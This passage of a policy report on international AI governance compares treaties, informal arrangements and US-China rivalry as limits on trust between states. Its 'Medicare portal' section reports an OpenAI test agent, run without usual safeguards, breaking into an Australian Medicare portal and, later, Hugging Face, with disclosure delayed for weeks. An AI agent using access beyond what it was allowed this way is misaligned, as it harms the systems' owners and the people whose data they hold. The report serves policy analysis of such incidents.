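Other governments can still treat a domestic law as evidence of a state's intentions, because a law that forces the country's leading companies to slow down or spend money is harder to fake than a summit speech. Its value as evidence depends on whether outsiders can see it being enforced and on what it leaves out, since a state can regulate its chatbots strictly while racing to build a military system.

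A treaty can turn a domestic law into a commitment to other states by requiring each party to keep such a law. Norway's declaration under the Council of Europe convention would work roughly this way. If Norway ratified and the convention entered into force, repealing its implementing rules without replacing them could breach a duty to the other parties. The United States and China have no such duty to each other, so each can loosen its rules on frontier models without asking the other.

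## The case that scattered, non-binding rules weaken trust

Supporters of this view think the form of today's AI governance itself causes mistrust. Governments can sign texts without giving anything up, choose among forums and leave when they like, so they learn little about what other governments will do. Supporters usually propose a binding agreement with precise terms and some way of checking compliance, at least for the most dangerous kinds of AI.

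### Calls for binding rules

The best-known appeal is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two civil-society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched at the United Nations in September 2025. A red line is a ban on an AI use or behaviour that is too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. The signatories urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines "with robust enforcement mechanisms". The organisers want any treaty to list its prohibitions, provide for auditable verification and appoint an independent body to oversee it.

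More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science. The signatories include Andrew Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University in Beijing and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation. Support therefore comes from both sides of the US-China rivalry and from within the AI industry, but none of these signatures commits a government.

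The organisers suggested that governments endorse initial red lines at the New Delhi summit and define a fuller set at the UN meeting in Geneva, but neither happened. The organisers found that the same six areas of risk, including help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control and offensive hacking, came up independently at all their workshops. But naming an area of risk is much easier than defining a violation, and the campaign does not endorse any specific red line.

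Other supporters have drafted treaties. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, enforced by limiting computing power. It borrowed principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group in California, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly surpasses human abilities. The researchers say many of their numerical thresholds are guesses that need further study.

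Csernatoni (2024) argued in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, published by the think tank Carnegie Europe, that AI summits had become "pageantry", producing symbolic declarations while governments and companies competed to set the rules. She wants summits to lead to binding treaties, but she would keep several specialised institutions and coordinate them formally. China's government calls for a central UN role in AI governance.

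### How weak and scattered commitments reduce trust

A promise is informative if some governments would be unwilling to make it. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* point out that all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its recommendation on AI ethics, which calls for prohibiting the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. Few people would conclude that all 193 governments have given up mass surveillance. Csernatoni uses the recommendation as an example of "good intentions without teeth".

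Voters or allies can punish a government for breaking even a non-binding promise, but they need to identify a clear breach, which is hard when definitions differ. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the organisers of the red-lines campaign say that the companies' definitions would need to be harmonised and strengthened. The same problem could arise between states. Suppose two governments promise not to release models with "dangerous" hacking abilities. One means models that help a beginner plan an attack, and the other means models that can carry out an attack unaided. The second government could release a model that helps beginners and sincerely believe it had kept its promise, while the first considered the release a violation. An insincere government could offer the same defence, so the dispute would damage trust without revealing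 whether the second government had acted in bad faith.

Governments can also engage in forum shopping, which means choosing the least demanding forum. This is harder where one institution dominates a subject. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) describes trade as highly, though not entirely, centralised under the World Trade Organization. AI has no equivalent institution. The United States and China have both endorsed only two of the four sets of summit declarations, those from Bletchley and New Delhi, and neither text includes Seoul's plan for risk thresholds. This pattern is consistent with forum shopping but does not prove it, since the hosts' priorities and poor relations between governments also affect who signs.

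Forum shopping weakens trust because a government can join an undemanding body and present its membership as cooperation. Other governments then have to guess whether it avoided the stricter forum over a real disagreement or to escape a duty. Companies have a similar choice if they can move to countries with looser rules, which is one reason the red-lines organisers want a treaty to harmonise national laws. Cihon and colleagues were more cautious about whether having many forums is harmful, and recommended monitoring existing efforts to see whether they were organising themselves or proving insufficient.

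A government can abandon a non-binding declaration without telling anyone, as happened with Seoul's plan for risk thresholds. Many treaties, by contrast, require notice before withdrawal, which warns the other parties and gives them time to respond. Without that notice, a cautious government has to consider that another's promise may already have lapsed.

Elections make this worse. Csernatoni warned a month before the 2024 US election that the result could sharply change the direction of some signatories to the Council of Europe's convention. A new government could still leave a ratified treaty, but ratification would usually make leaving slower and more visible.

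When a declaration is easy to sign, refusing to sign can also make a government look less trustworthy. Suppose half of all governments are sincere. Nine in ten sincere governments sign, and the rest refuse because of a minor objection to the wording. Eight in ten insincere governments also sign. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a government is sincere rises from 50% to only 53% if it signs, but falls to 33% if it refuses. The sincere governments that refuse therefore lose trust over a minor objection.

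In this example, average trust across all governments stays at 50% because far more governments sign than refuse. But the refusers may matter more than the average. In Paris, they included the United States and the United Kingdom. A foreign official who saw only the signatory list could easily have concluded that Britain opposed global AI governance, when it had reportedly objected that the text did too little to support it. Governments that talk regularly are less likely to make this mistake, since they can ask each other for their reasons.

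### The Medicare portal

A case from Australia shows what can happen when a company has no agreed duty to disclose an incident. In June 2026, OpenAI ran an internal test in which an AI agent, a model that can take actions such as using websites, had to research public spending on medicine. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system.

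Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The breach took place early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States). OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, that the agent had made the server carry out instructions without an account or password. It had read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

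After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, OpenAI began reviewing past agent runs for similar incidents. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after learning of it. The email went to a mailbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it the following afternoon. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email arrived.

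Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese nevertheless complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about how late the warning came and how it was delivered. OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts".

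Australian law does not appear to have required OpenAI to notify anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the decision was up to them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the inquiry the company had been looking for "a standard to apply to our voluntary actions", according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

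The government's own review supports the companies' testimony, though that testimony is not a legal ruling. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes a recommendation that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which suggests that developers do not already have such a duty. Australia does require operators of certain critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, according to CNA's *AI accelerating cyber threats, making regional cooperation crucial*, but OpenAI did not operate the portal.

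The intrusion itself may have been a crime under Australian law, which prohibits computer intrusions. Marles said in September that the incident raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law. The federal police later told the inquiry that they had not begun investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, which reported the police's answer, also states that the agent broke no current law, but the lack of an investigation does not establish that.

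So OpenAI had no deadline, no required recipient and no agreed description of what it had to report. It chose to wait until it knew more, which Australian ministers considered unacceptable. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The government had depended on OpenAI's willingness to disclose its own mistake, and it had reason to wonder what other companies had not disclosed.

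Australia had endorsed the Seoul Declaration and helped found the network of testing institutes, but neither gave it a right to a warning. Even if the breach had counted as a critical safety incident under California's law, OpenAI would have reported it to the state's emergency office, not to the Australian government.

The case is better evidence for binding rules than for a single international text. Australia can close much of the gap by itself. In November it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced plans for a regulator with power to penalise developers. But a legal deadline would not have fixed the delays inside the Australian government. OpenAI also improved without being legally required to. After the public criticism, it warned the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours.

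A common rule would be more useful when incidents affect many countries. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about cyber incidents involving its agents, and each country could set its own deadline and definition of an incident. The stakes would also be higher between rivals. If the portal had belonged to the Chinese government, officials in Beijing would have had to judge whether an American company's agent had broken in by accident or on purpose. An email arriving twelve weeks late would have been poor evidence of an accident. A prompt warning under an agreed deadline would at least have suggested that nobody was trying to hide the breach.

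### Whether a treaty would do better

Critics object that a universal treaty would take years to negotiate and would settle on the weakest terms, because any government whose participation mattered could hold out for softer wording. They can point to the Council of Europe's convention. Csernatoni welcomed it as a legally binding model, but accepted that one could call it "a set of minimum standards with few obligations and rights" and noted that it lacked strong mechanisms for reporting and enforcing compliance. It still doesn't have enough ratifications to take effect.

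The red-lines organisers partly accept this objection. They see it as an advantage that red lines are "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". Even hostile governments want to avoid an engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody can shut down, so a minimal agreement on those dangers might be valuable. This argument is less convincing for abilities that governments want for themselves. One of the campaign's example red lines would prohibit the "uncontrolled release" of hacking agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. A government could accept that prohibition and still keep such an agent for its own military, which its rivals would fear.

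A treaty does not have to include every state or settle everything at once, though. The organisers suggest that a "coalition of the willing" could start, perhaps drawn from countries already in the G7's Hiroshima process. Governments could also agree on a general framework first and add stricter protocols later, as they did to protect the ozone layer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would leave many details out of the main text. It compares this to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which each country settled the specifics of inspections with the International Atomic Energy Agency. The paper also expects separate agreements to cover different parts of its plan, so even a very strict proposal does not need every rule in one document.

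These routes avoid the delays of a universal treaty, but each has problems. A coalition built on the Hiroshima process would begin without China, so it would mostly build trust among governments already on good terms. A treaty between Washington and Beijing would address the most important relationship, but both governments would need some initial trust in each other or very good verification before signing. A framework can stall if its members never agree on the stricter protocols, leaving another text that governments can sign without giving up much.

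## The case that overlapping informal arrangements work well enough

People who defend the present patchwork prefer it to the treaties that governments could realistically agree on, which would probably be slow to arrive and weak, though they rarely call it ideal. On this view, governments learn to trust each other by working together on small practical matters, which they can start doing without a treaty.

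### Regime complexes

In 2004 Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term "regime complex" for a set of partly overlapping institutions that govern one subject, none of which ranks above the others. Their example was plant genetic resources. A UN food agency, a biodiversity treaty and the trade rules on patents all dealt with who could own seeds and genes, and governments moved between them looking for rules they preferred.

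Raustiala and Victor mostly described a pattern, which Keohane and Victor (2010) partly defended in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*. Keohane and Victor thought that efforts to build a comprehensive climate regime would probably fail, and that a "loosely coupled set of specific regimes" could do better than any politically feasible comprehensive regime. Its main advantages were flexibility and adaptability, which matter most when uncertainty is high.

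In a lecture of the same title, Keohane (2010) conceded that an optimal comprehensive regime would still be better. A regime complex also has to meet standards, which Harvard's Belfer Center lists as coherence, effectiveness, determinacy, sustainability, accountability and epistemic quality (roughly, whether the rules rest on sound knowledge). The Center adds that the climate arrangements were not meeting them. AI governance would struggle with at least two, because the summit declarations are too vague to be determinate and hardly anyone holds governments to account for carrying them out.

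### Why states choose informal agreements

Charles Lipson (1991), in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?*, argued that governments may choose informal agreements to act quickly, avoid ratification, keep a pledge inconspicuous or leave room to change the terms later. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, added that softer commitments are easier to negotiate, leave states more freedom to decide for themselves and let governments learn how a rule works before committing further.

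Informal arrangements on AI have come together much faster than binding ones. Within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the G7 had issued the Hiroshima code, 28 countries had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and the White House had obtained voluntary commitments from leading developers. The Council of Europe's binding convention still needs ratifications.

Informal arrangements are easy to revise, which is valuable because nobody knows which rules will still make sense in a few years. If a treaty signed in 2023 had capped the computing power used to train a model, it could have missed some of the models it was meant to catch, because developers have since released models such as DeepSeek's R1 that outperform larger ones at some tasks with less computing power. Governments could amend a declaration at the next summit, while amending a treaty might take another round of ratifications.

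Informality also reduces the fear of being locked in. A government that does not know whether it will be leading or trailing in five years may refuse a permanent limit but accept one it can revisit. As in the monitored version of the earlier game, a state needs less trust to begin if it can drop its restraint as soon as it sees cheating. But an insincere state could leave just as easily, so an informal promise reveals less about a state's intentions. Lipson recognised that treaties exist partly to make promises more credible by putting a government's reputation at stake.

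### The argument for a network

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) made the fullest version of this argument for AI in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, a Brookings Institution paper. They consider it premature to consolidate AI governance and prefer a "network of networks", modelled on the internet. If one forum stalls, governments can continue in another. Some duplication is useful because it produces natural experiments, in which some efforts succeed and others fail.

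Supporters of informal arrangements mainly cite the G7, where a small group worked quickly and larger bodies spread the results. Japan raised AI there in 2016, the OECD developed the work into principles by 2019, and the G20 drew on those principles. In 2023 the White House commitments became the basis for the Hiroshima code, and the OECD later built its reporting scheme around the code. At least 49 governments outside the G7 joined a group supporting the code.

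The comparison with the internet is weaker for agreements to limit AI. A network operator that rejects the internet's common protocols cuts itself off, so it has a strong reason to adopt them. A state that rejects limits on frontier AI might gain an advantage over those that accept them. Kerry and colleagues partly recognise this. They expect the deepest cooperation among like-minded allies and only narrow common ground in wider groups. They also say that limits on military AI depend on the United States and China agreeing first. Meta, Microsoft and Google, which have an interest in light regulation, fund Brookings or the Brussels institute where one of the paper's authors works, although both institutes say their research is independent.

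Klein and Patrick's 2024 working paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, likewise treats some fragmentation as inevitable. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) summarises their proposal as one in which different states would join different initiatives, and non-binding declarations could lead to later agreements.

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) supports the network model with Elinor Ostrom's research on water and fisheries, which showed that people could manage a shared resource through many overlapping bodies. However, the users in Ostrom's successful cases generally monitored one another and punished those who took too much, and informal AI arrangements mostly lack both monitoring and punishment.

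The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* goes further and treats incompatible national rules as something to work with. But it concerns the adoption of AI in settings such as banks, laboratories and city governments, and its advice is mainly for companies. A bank can learn to follow two countries' rules on credit decisions, but that would not show China whether the United States would hold back a dangerous model.

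### What 327 documents have in common

The largest body of evidence for this view comes from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy. Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025), in *Pragmatic pluralism*, examined 327 policy documents and press releases that mention AI, published between 2015 and 2024 on the official websites of four forums:

- 72 from Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies that includes the United States and China;
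- 85 from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN);
- 99 from the African Union;
- 71 from the G20, a group of major economies.

*Moving Beyond Competition*, an earlier Bennett School of Public Policy study of 714 documents, had covered the UN, the OECD, the World Trade Organization and NATO, so the later study covered forums with mainly non-Western members.

A language model did the first round of coding. Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2024) had piloted the method on 63 UN documents in *Using ChatGPT for Thematic Analysis*. Their customised GPT model produced more than 700 codes, or short labels, each with a supporting quotation. In the larger study, the researchers checked the quotations by hand, grouped the codes into themes, and counted a theme as a forum's priority if it came up at least eight times in that forum's documents.

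All four forums shared ten themes, including digital transformation, education and skills, gender equality, work, and climate policy. Three of the four shared another five, among them data governance and cybersecurity. Turobov and colleagues concluded that the forums agreed on which problems to solve but used different tools, a pattern they call "functional equivalence". For instance, to reduce bias, APEC favours regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out systems under supervision, while the African Union wants datasets that represent African cultures.

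The agreement is real but shallow. Eight mentions in 72 documents is a low threshold, and documents chosen because they mention AI will almost inevitably share themes such as "AI strategy and policy". The researchers' "AI risks" theme is not among the fifteen that at least three forums shared, so their results show little about whether governments agree on the dangers of frontier models. There are more recent signs of such agreement. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from GCSP, a security-policy centre in Geneva, notes that China and the United Arab Emirates have published frontier risk frameworks and that Brazil and South Korea have passed laws.

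Functional equivalence is also a permissive idea. APEC and the G20 want data to move freely across borders, while ASEAN and the African Union emphasise local control. Turobov and colleagues accept that nobody could merge these approaches into one policy, but still call them equivalent because each organisation's approach addresses its own members' problems. By that standard, a state that restrained its AI developers and one that raced to develop AI could have equivalent policies, if each was responding sensibly to its own position.

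Using a different coding scheme, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) found a divide in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*. They scored fifteen AI instruments and institutions by adding each one's emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, and subtracting its emphasis on rights and safety. The EU's AI Act scored −2, ASEAN's guide 0, the African Union's strategy +1.5 and the plan for WAICO +2. This does not contradict the Cambridge results, since forums can discuss the same subjects and still have different priorities. Guey and colleagues cite a 2019 review by Anna Jobin and others of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, which found apparent agreement on a few principles but wide disagreement about their meaning.

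Comparing texts can show that governments recognise the same problems and share some vocabulary. It can also identify public positions that critics can quote if a government later reverses itself. But it cannot show whether anyone has acted on the texts. Turobov and colleagues write that ASEAN "mandates" safeguards against bias, but the ASEAN guide they quote says only that organisations using AI "should" have them. They also argue that forums can achieve better compliance by training officials than by threatening penalties. That is plausible where the obstacle is a shortage of skilled staff, but a collection of policy documents can't test it. The argument is also less relevant to the United States and China, which could afford to test their models properly and may have other reasons not to.

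### Building trust in steps

Informal arrangements might build trust in steps, starting with vocabulary. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarises a meeting of officials and experts. Participants asked for common terms, including a clear line between a near miss and a failure. They thought most differences between countries' rules came from language and infrastructure rather than underlying goals. Agreed terms would prevent disputes like the one in the earlier example, where two governments sincerely meant different things by "dangerous" hacking.

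Governments with shared terms could then run the same tests on the same models, as the network of testing institutes is trying to do. Joint testing would put their technical staff in regular contact, so an official who saw a worrying result could ask a foreign colleague about it before assuming the worst. After some years, governments might accept each other's test results and eventually promise to delay any model that failed an agreed test.

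Turobov and colleagues propose starting with practical projects, such as using AI for flood prediction or literacy, and moving to more sensitive subjects once the participants have built trust. But a government planning to cheat on frontier AI would readily help predict floods, so its help would be little evidence that it can be trusted. In Kydd's two-round game, the size of the first step matters a great deal.

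This example uses the earlier payoffs and assumes that each state starts with trust of 1/3. The stakes in the first round are *s* times those in the second. Sincere states restrain in the first round, then restrain again only if the other did. In the first round, an insincere state averages 3*s* by racing and 4*s*/3 by restraining, so pretending to be sincere lowers its first-round payoff by 5*s*/3. A sincere partner will then restrain again in the second round, so the insincere state can race and get 5 instead of 2. One partner in three is sincere, so pretending raises its second-round payoff by 1 on average. An insincere state will therefore pretend when 5*s*/3 is less than 1, that is, when *s* is below 3/5.

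A sincere state will take the first step only if *s* is at most 2/3. The useful range is narrow, and the exact numbers depend on the illustrative payoffs. But a shared glossary or a flood-prediction project has stakes near zero, far too low to distinguish sincere states from insincere ones.

Small steps can still help by preventing misunderstandings and by making later promises precise enough to check. They reveal more about a government's intentions when they require it to risk or give up something. Letting a rival's experts help test an unreleased model would be a much better signal than attending a workshop with them, because a government with something to hide would be more reluctant to allow the testing.

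### From voluntary text to law

In California, a voluntary practice became law. Anthropic and OpenAI began publishing safety frameworks in 2023, when no law required them to. The California legislature passed a frontier AI act in 2025, noting in its findings that major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily but that not all of them were reporting consistently. The act made publication compulsory for large developers. Because the companies had already shown that publishing a framework was feasible, it was harder for them to argue that a legal requirement would be unworkable.

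Definitions have also moved into law. The OECD revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023, and the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention use very similar wording. A shared definition makes laws easier to compare, although it does not restrain anyone by itself.

Singapore has come closest to a voluntary route to common test methods. Its government released two free testing toolkits, AI Verify and Project Moonshot, and set up a scheme that matches companies with outside testers who check for problems such as discrimination in hiring. Tanner and colleagues report that demand for the scheme led to an accreditation programme for testers, without new legislation. The tests mostly cover ordinary commercial uses, and other countries do not have to accept the results.

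Other texts, such as the Hiroshima code, have stayed voluntary. California's case was different because a legislature with authority over the companies chose to act, and no legislature has that authority over the United States and China.

### Who benefits from fragmentation

Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs (2007), in *The Empire's New Clothes*, argued that fragmentation serves powerful states. When negotiations take place in many narrow forums, weaker states find it harder to trade support on one issue for support on another, which makes it harder for them to form lasting coalitions. Powerful states can also avoid creating strong permanent institutions. They can move to a new forum when the old one becomes too responsive to weaker members, whereas a small state that leaves will have few followers.

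AI governance gives some support to critics of overlapping arrangements. The appendix to Turobov and colleagues' study quotes ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, as saying in 2024 that only seven of the UN's 193 members belonged to the major AI governance initiatives, while 118 were missing. Participants at the meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarised thought the work of reconciling overlapping rules fell hardest on smaller organisations and public bodies. Guey and colleagues interpret WAICO as "competitive regime creation", in which states dissatisfied with existing institutions build new ones. China found 28 other founding members for WAICO, which few other dissatisfied governments could do.

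The best argument for overlapping arrangements is that weaker states can take advantage of competition between powerful ones. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes how South Korea, Singapore and India delay commitments, align with different powers on different issues, and mediate between competing sets of norms. ASEAN works with American, Chinese and Indian initiatives at the same time. A government with several possible partners can bargain for better terms than one with a single forum to join.

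A central forum would not necessarily treat weaker states better, either. In 2024 a UN advisory body proposed a fund, managed by the UN Secretariat, to help countries develop their AI capacity. Kerry and colleagues report that the General Assembly did not support the fund and called for partnerships instead. They connect this outcome with tension between the United States and China. Benvenisti and Downs could reasonably answer that powerful states had once again kept a universal institution weak, but this also suggests that moving everything to the UN would not remove those states' advantage.

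The reply is more convincing for access to technology than for restraint. Singapore can negotiate for investment or a role in setting test standards because Washington and Beijing both want its cooperation. It has much less to offer either of them to persuade them to hold back a model they consider vital to their security. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) similarly argues that overlapping institutions govern commercial AI, but that military programmes and chip export controls belong to opposed security blocs that are not trying to solve a common problem.

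## The case that rivalry, not the form of agreement, limits trust

People who hold this view think rivalry causes fragmentation. The United States and China both hope for a large advantage from frontier AI, and each expects the other to use such an advantage if it gets one. Neither will therefore accept serious limits, so they sign only texts that require little of them. Better drafting would not help, because each state's mistrust rests on a fairly accurate idea of what the other would do.

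### The security dilemma and relative gains

A security dilemma arises when a state's efforts to protect itself make other states less safe. Suppose a government builds a model that finds weaknesses in computer networks, intending only to repair its own. The model could also find weaknesses in a rival's networks. The rival cannot be sure of the government's intentions, so it builds a similar model. The first government then concludes that it was right to start, and both have more to fear even though neither wanted to attack.

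In the earlier stag hunt, enough trust would lead two such states to restraint. Trust is less useful when states worry about relative gains, meaning how well they do compared with a rival. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) attributes that worry to the lack of any central authority to protect states from one another, so a state may guard its relative power without wanting to dominate anyone. The paper argues that AI greatly raises the stakes, because superintelligence could speed up all later military innovation and leave a state's rivals at its mercy.

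To see the effect of rivalry in the stag hunt, suppose each state subtracts half of its rival's original payoff from its own. Mutual restraint was worth 4 to each state, so it is now worth 4 − 2 = 2. A state that races against a restrained rival still gets 3, because the rival's original payoff was 0.

| | The other restrains | The other races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restrain | 2 | −1.5 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

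Racing is now the better choice whatever the other state does, so even a government certain of its rival's restraint would race. If a state subtracts *w* times its rival's payoff from its own, mutual restraint is worth 4 − 4*w*. Once *w* exceeds 1/4, that is less than the 3 it gets by racing while its rival holds back. As long as *w* is below 1, both states still prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If *w* reached 1, both outcomes would be worth 0, and the two governments would have nothing to negotiate about.

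Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use a prisoner's dilemma to present the case for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as capable as the best humans at every cognitive task. They reject that case because they doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else and think racing makes several catastrophes more likely, including a preventive war and the loss of human control over AI. In the table above, if racing while the other side held back carried an expected loss of more than 1, restraint would be the better reply to restraint, and trust would matter again.

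The dispute therefore depends partly on how governments weigh those dangers. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials might accept a risk of 10% or more of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who set a limit of three in a million on the risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

### Why the United States rejects global rules

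The US government has repeatedly rejected centralized international control of AI. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, told the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". He spoke straight after China's representative, Ma Zhaoxu, had backed a central role for the UN in AI governance, according to the UN's automatic transcript of the meeting, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025).

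Kratsios told the Council that excessive regulation would encourage centralisation, stifle innovation and make it more likely that someone would use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He called worries about existential risk an ideological fixation, and said a good future depended on free citizens and sovereign nations. He accepted that misuse of AI could weaken deterrence and destabilise relations between states, but the safeguards he cited for national security systems came from American law.

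Kratsios repeated the rejection in New Delhi in February 2026. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), he argued that governance had to be local and that focusing on speculative risks protected established companies and shut out developing countries. He advised governments against joining international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". The United States still endorsed the summit's voluntary declaration, which suggests that it objects mainly to texts that would constrain it.

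President Trump took the same position at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. He said AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management but opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). The newspaper added that he had repeatedly warned that global rules could hold the United States back in its race with China. ABP Live's *APEC Summit* reports that he prefaced the remark by calling the United States the world leader in "Super Intelligence", his administration's term for AI. The same day, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

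These statements only partly support the rivalry view. A government that distrusted international bureaucracies and doubted the dangers of AI would reject global rules even if China had no AI industry. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* links the American position to both scepticism about large-scale risks and the aim of continued technological dominance. A future president might not share that scepticism. However, the previous administration was friendlier to international forums, and none of the texts it joined limited American frontier models.

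### Chatham House on the deadlock

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the think tank Chatham House, conclude that "better-designed summits or clearer sets of principles" cannot resolve the conflict between the leading players. In their view, the United States has no incentive to restrict its AI industry by international agreement, because it can regulate its companies at home. China cannot accept checks that would give outsiders access to confidential training processes and model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, so China sees inspections as a theft risk.

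Washington can restrain American developers through domestic law, but it would need an agreement to secure restraint by Chinese ones. It therefore lacks an incentive to agree only if it doubts China would comply, expects to win the race anyway or sees little danger in it. The two countries' refusals also reinforce each other. Washington has little reason to believe a Chinese promise without inspection, and Beijing has little reason to let inspectors in without an American promise.

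Wilkinson and colleagues describe other obstacles besides rivalry. Smaller powers want access to the technology more than they want strict rules, and international institutions cannot enforce much. Regulators also have far less money than the companies they oversee, and ending the rivalry would not change that. They note that in 2023 the UK committed £100 million over two years to its new AI testing institute, less than the biggest private laboratories spend in a week.

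Wilkinson and colleagues think rapid progress may have to wait for a crisis that makes inaction too damaging. A crisis gives governments less time to decide and makes it harder for opponents to block action. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster led to international norms on nuclear safety, and the 2007–08 financial crisis led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter capital rules for banks. After the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attacks, governments strengthened their cyber authorities and clarified which state behaviour was unacceptable. They cite the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning.

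They want governments to prepare by drafting treaty frameworks, setting up diplomatic back-channels, and giving AI safety institutes formal powers to respond to a crisis. This advice makes sense only if the form of an agreement will matter once governments are willing to sign one.

The successful cases are weaker precedents for limits on frontier AI. They produced safety norms, bank rules and stronger cyber defences, none of which required a government to give up a lead over a military rival. An AI crisis could also deepen mistrust if each government blamed the other. The incidents involving OpenAI's agents in 2026 were much less serious than Chernobyl, and the clearest result so far between Washington and Beijing is a plan for an incident channel. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by VOA, thinks the modest results of the two countries' September summit may be close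 to the most their relationship allows. The United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

### What supporters would do instead

If agreements can't produce restraint, governments have to protect themselves in other ways. Some of these could reduce the need for trust, but most would also affect how much governments trust each other.

The simplest response to rivalry is to stay ahead. Kratsios (2025), in *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*, described the US action plan as an effort "to remain the leader in pioneering AI". Supporters of racing add that democracies should reach AGI before authoritarian states do. In principle, a state with a comfortable lead could slow down and test its models properly. But its rival cannot count on that, and may prefer to act before the gap grows. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore oppose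 an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. They expect that China would move to stop the project before it succeeded, and satellites could easily spot the facility.

Hendrycks and colleagues want export controls on AI chips more to keep the chips from terrorists than to slow rivals down. Sellers would need a licence naming each buyer, inspectors would check that the chips were still where the buyer had declared them, and the chips could report their own location. Hendrycks and colleagues hope China would guard its chips in a similar way, since neither China nor the United States gains if terrorists get them.

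American controls aimed at China may reduce what it could achieve by racing, but they may also convince it that the United States won't settle for parity. WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026) calls the controls a "perennial sore point for Beijing" and reports that Washington tightened its rules on remote access to chips in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. At the Security Council, Ma had objected to countries cutting supply chains and "erecting high fences around a small yard". Because the controls cost American chipmakers sales, they are a costly signal that Washington wants to keep China behind.

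*Superintelligence Strategy* mainly proposes deterrence. Under what Hendrycks and colleagues call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, each state threatens to sabotage any foreign project that looks like a bid for dominance. A state could start by spying, then secretly corrupt the project's training data, and then openly attack its data centre's power or cooling. It could also escalate to missile strikes, though Hendrycks and colleagues think these are probably unnecessary. They believe data centres are so hard to defend that this standoff is already the default.

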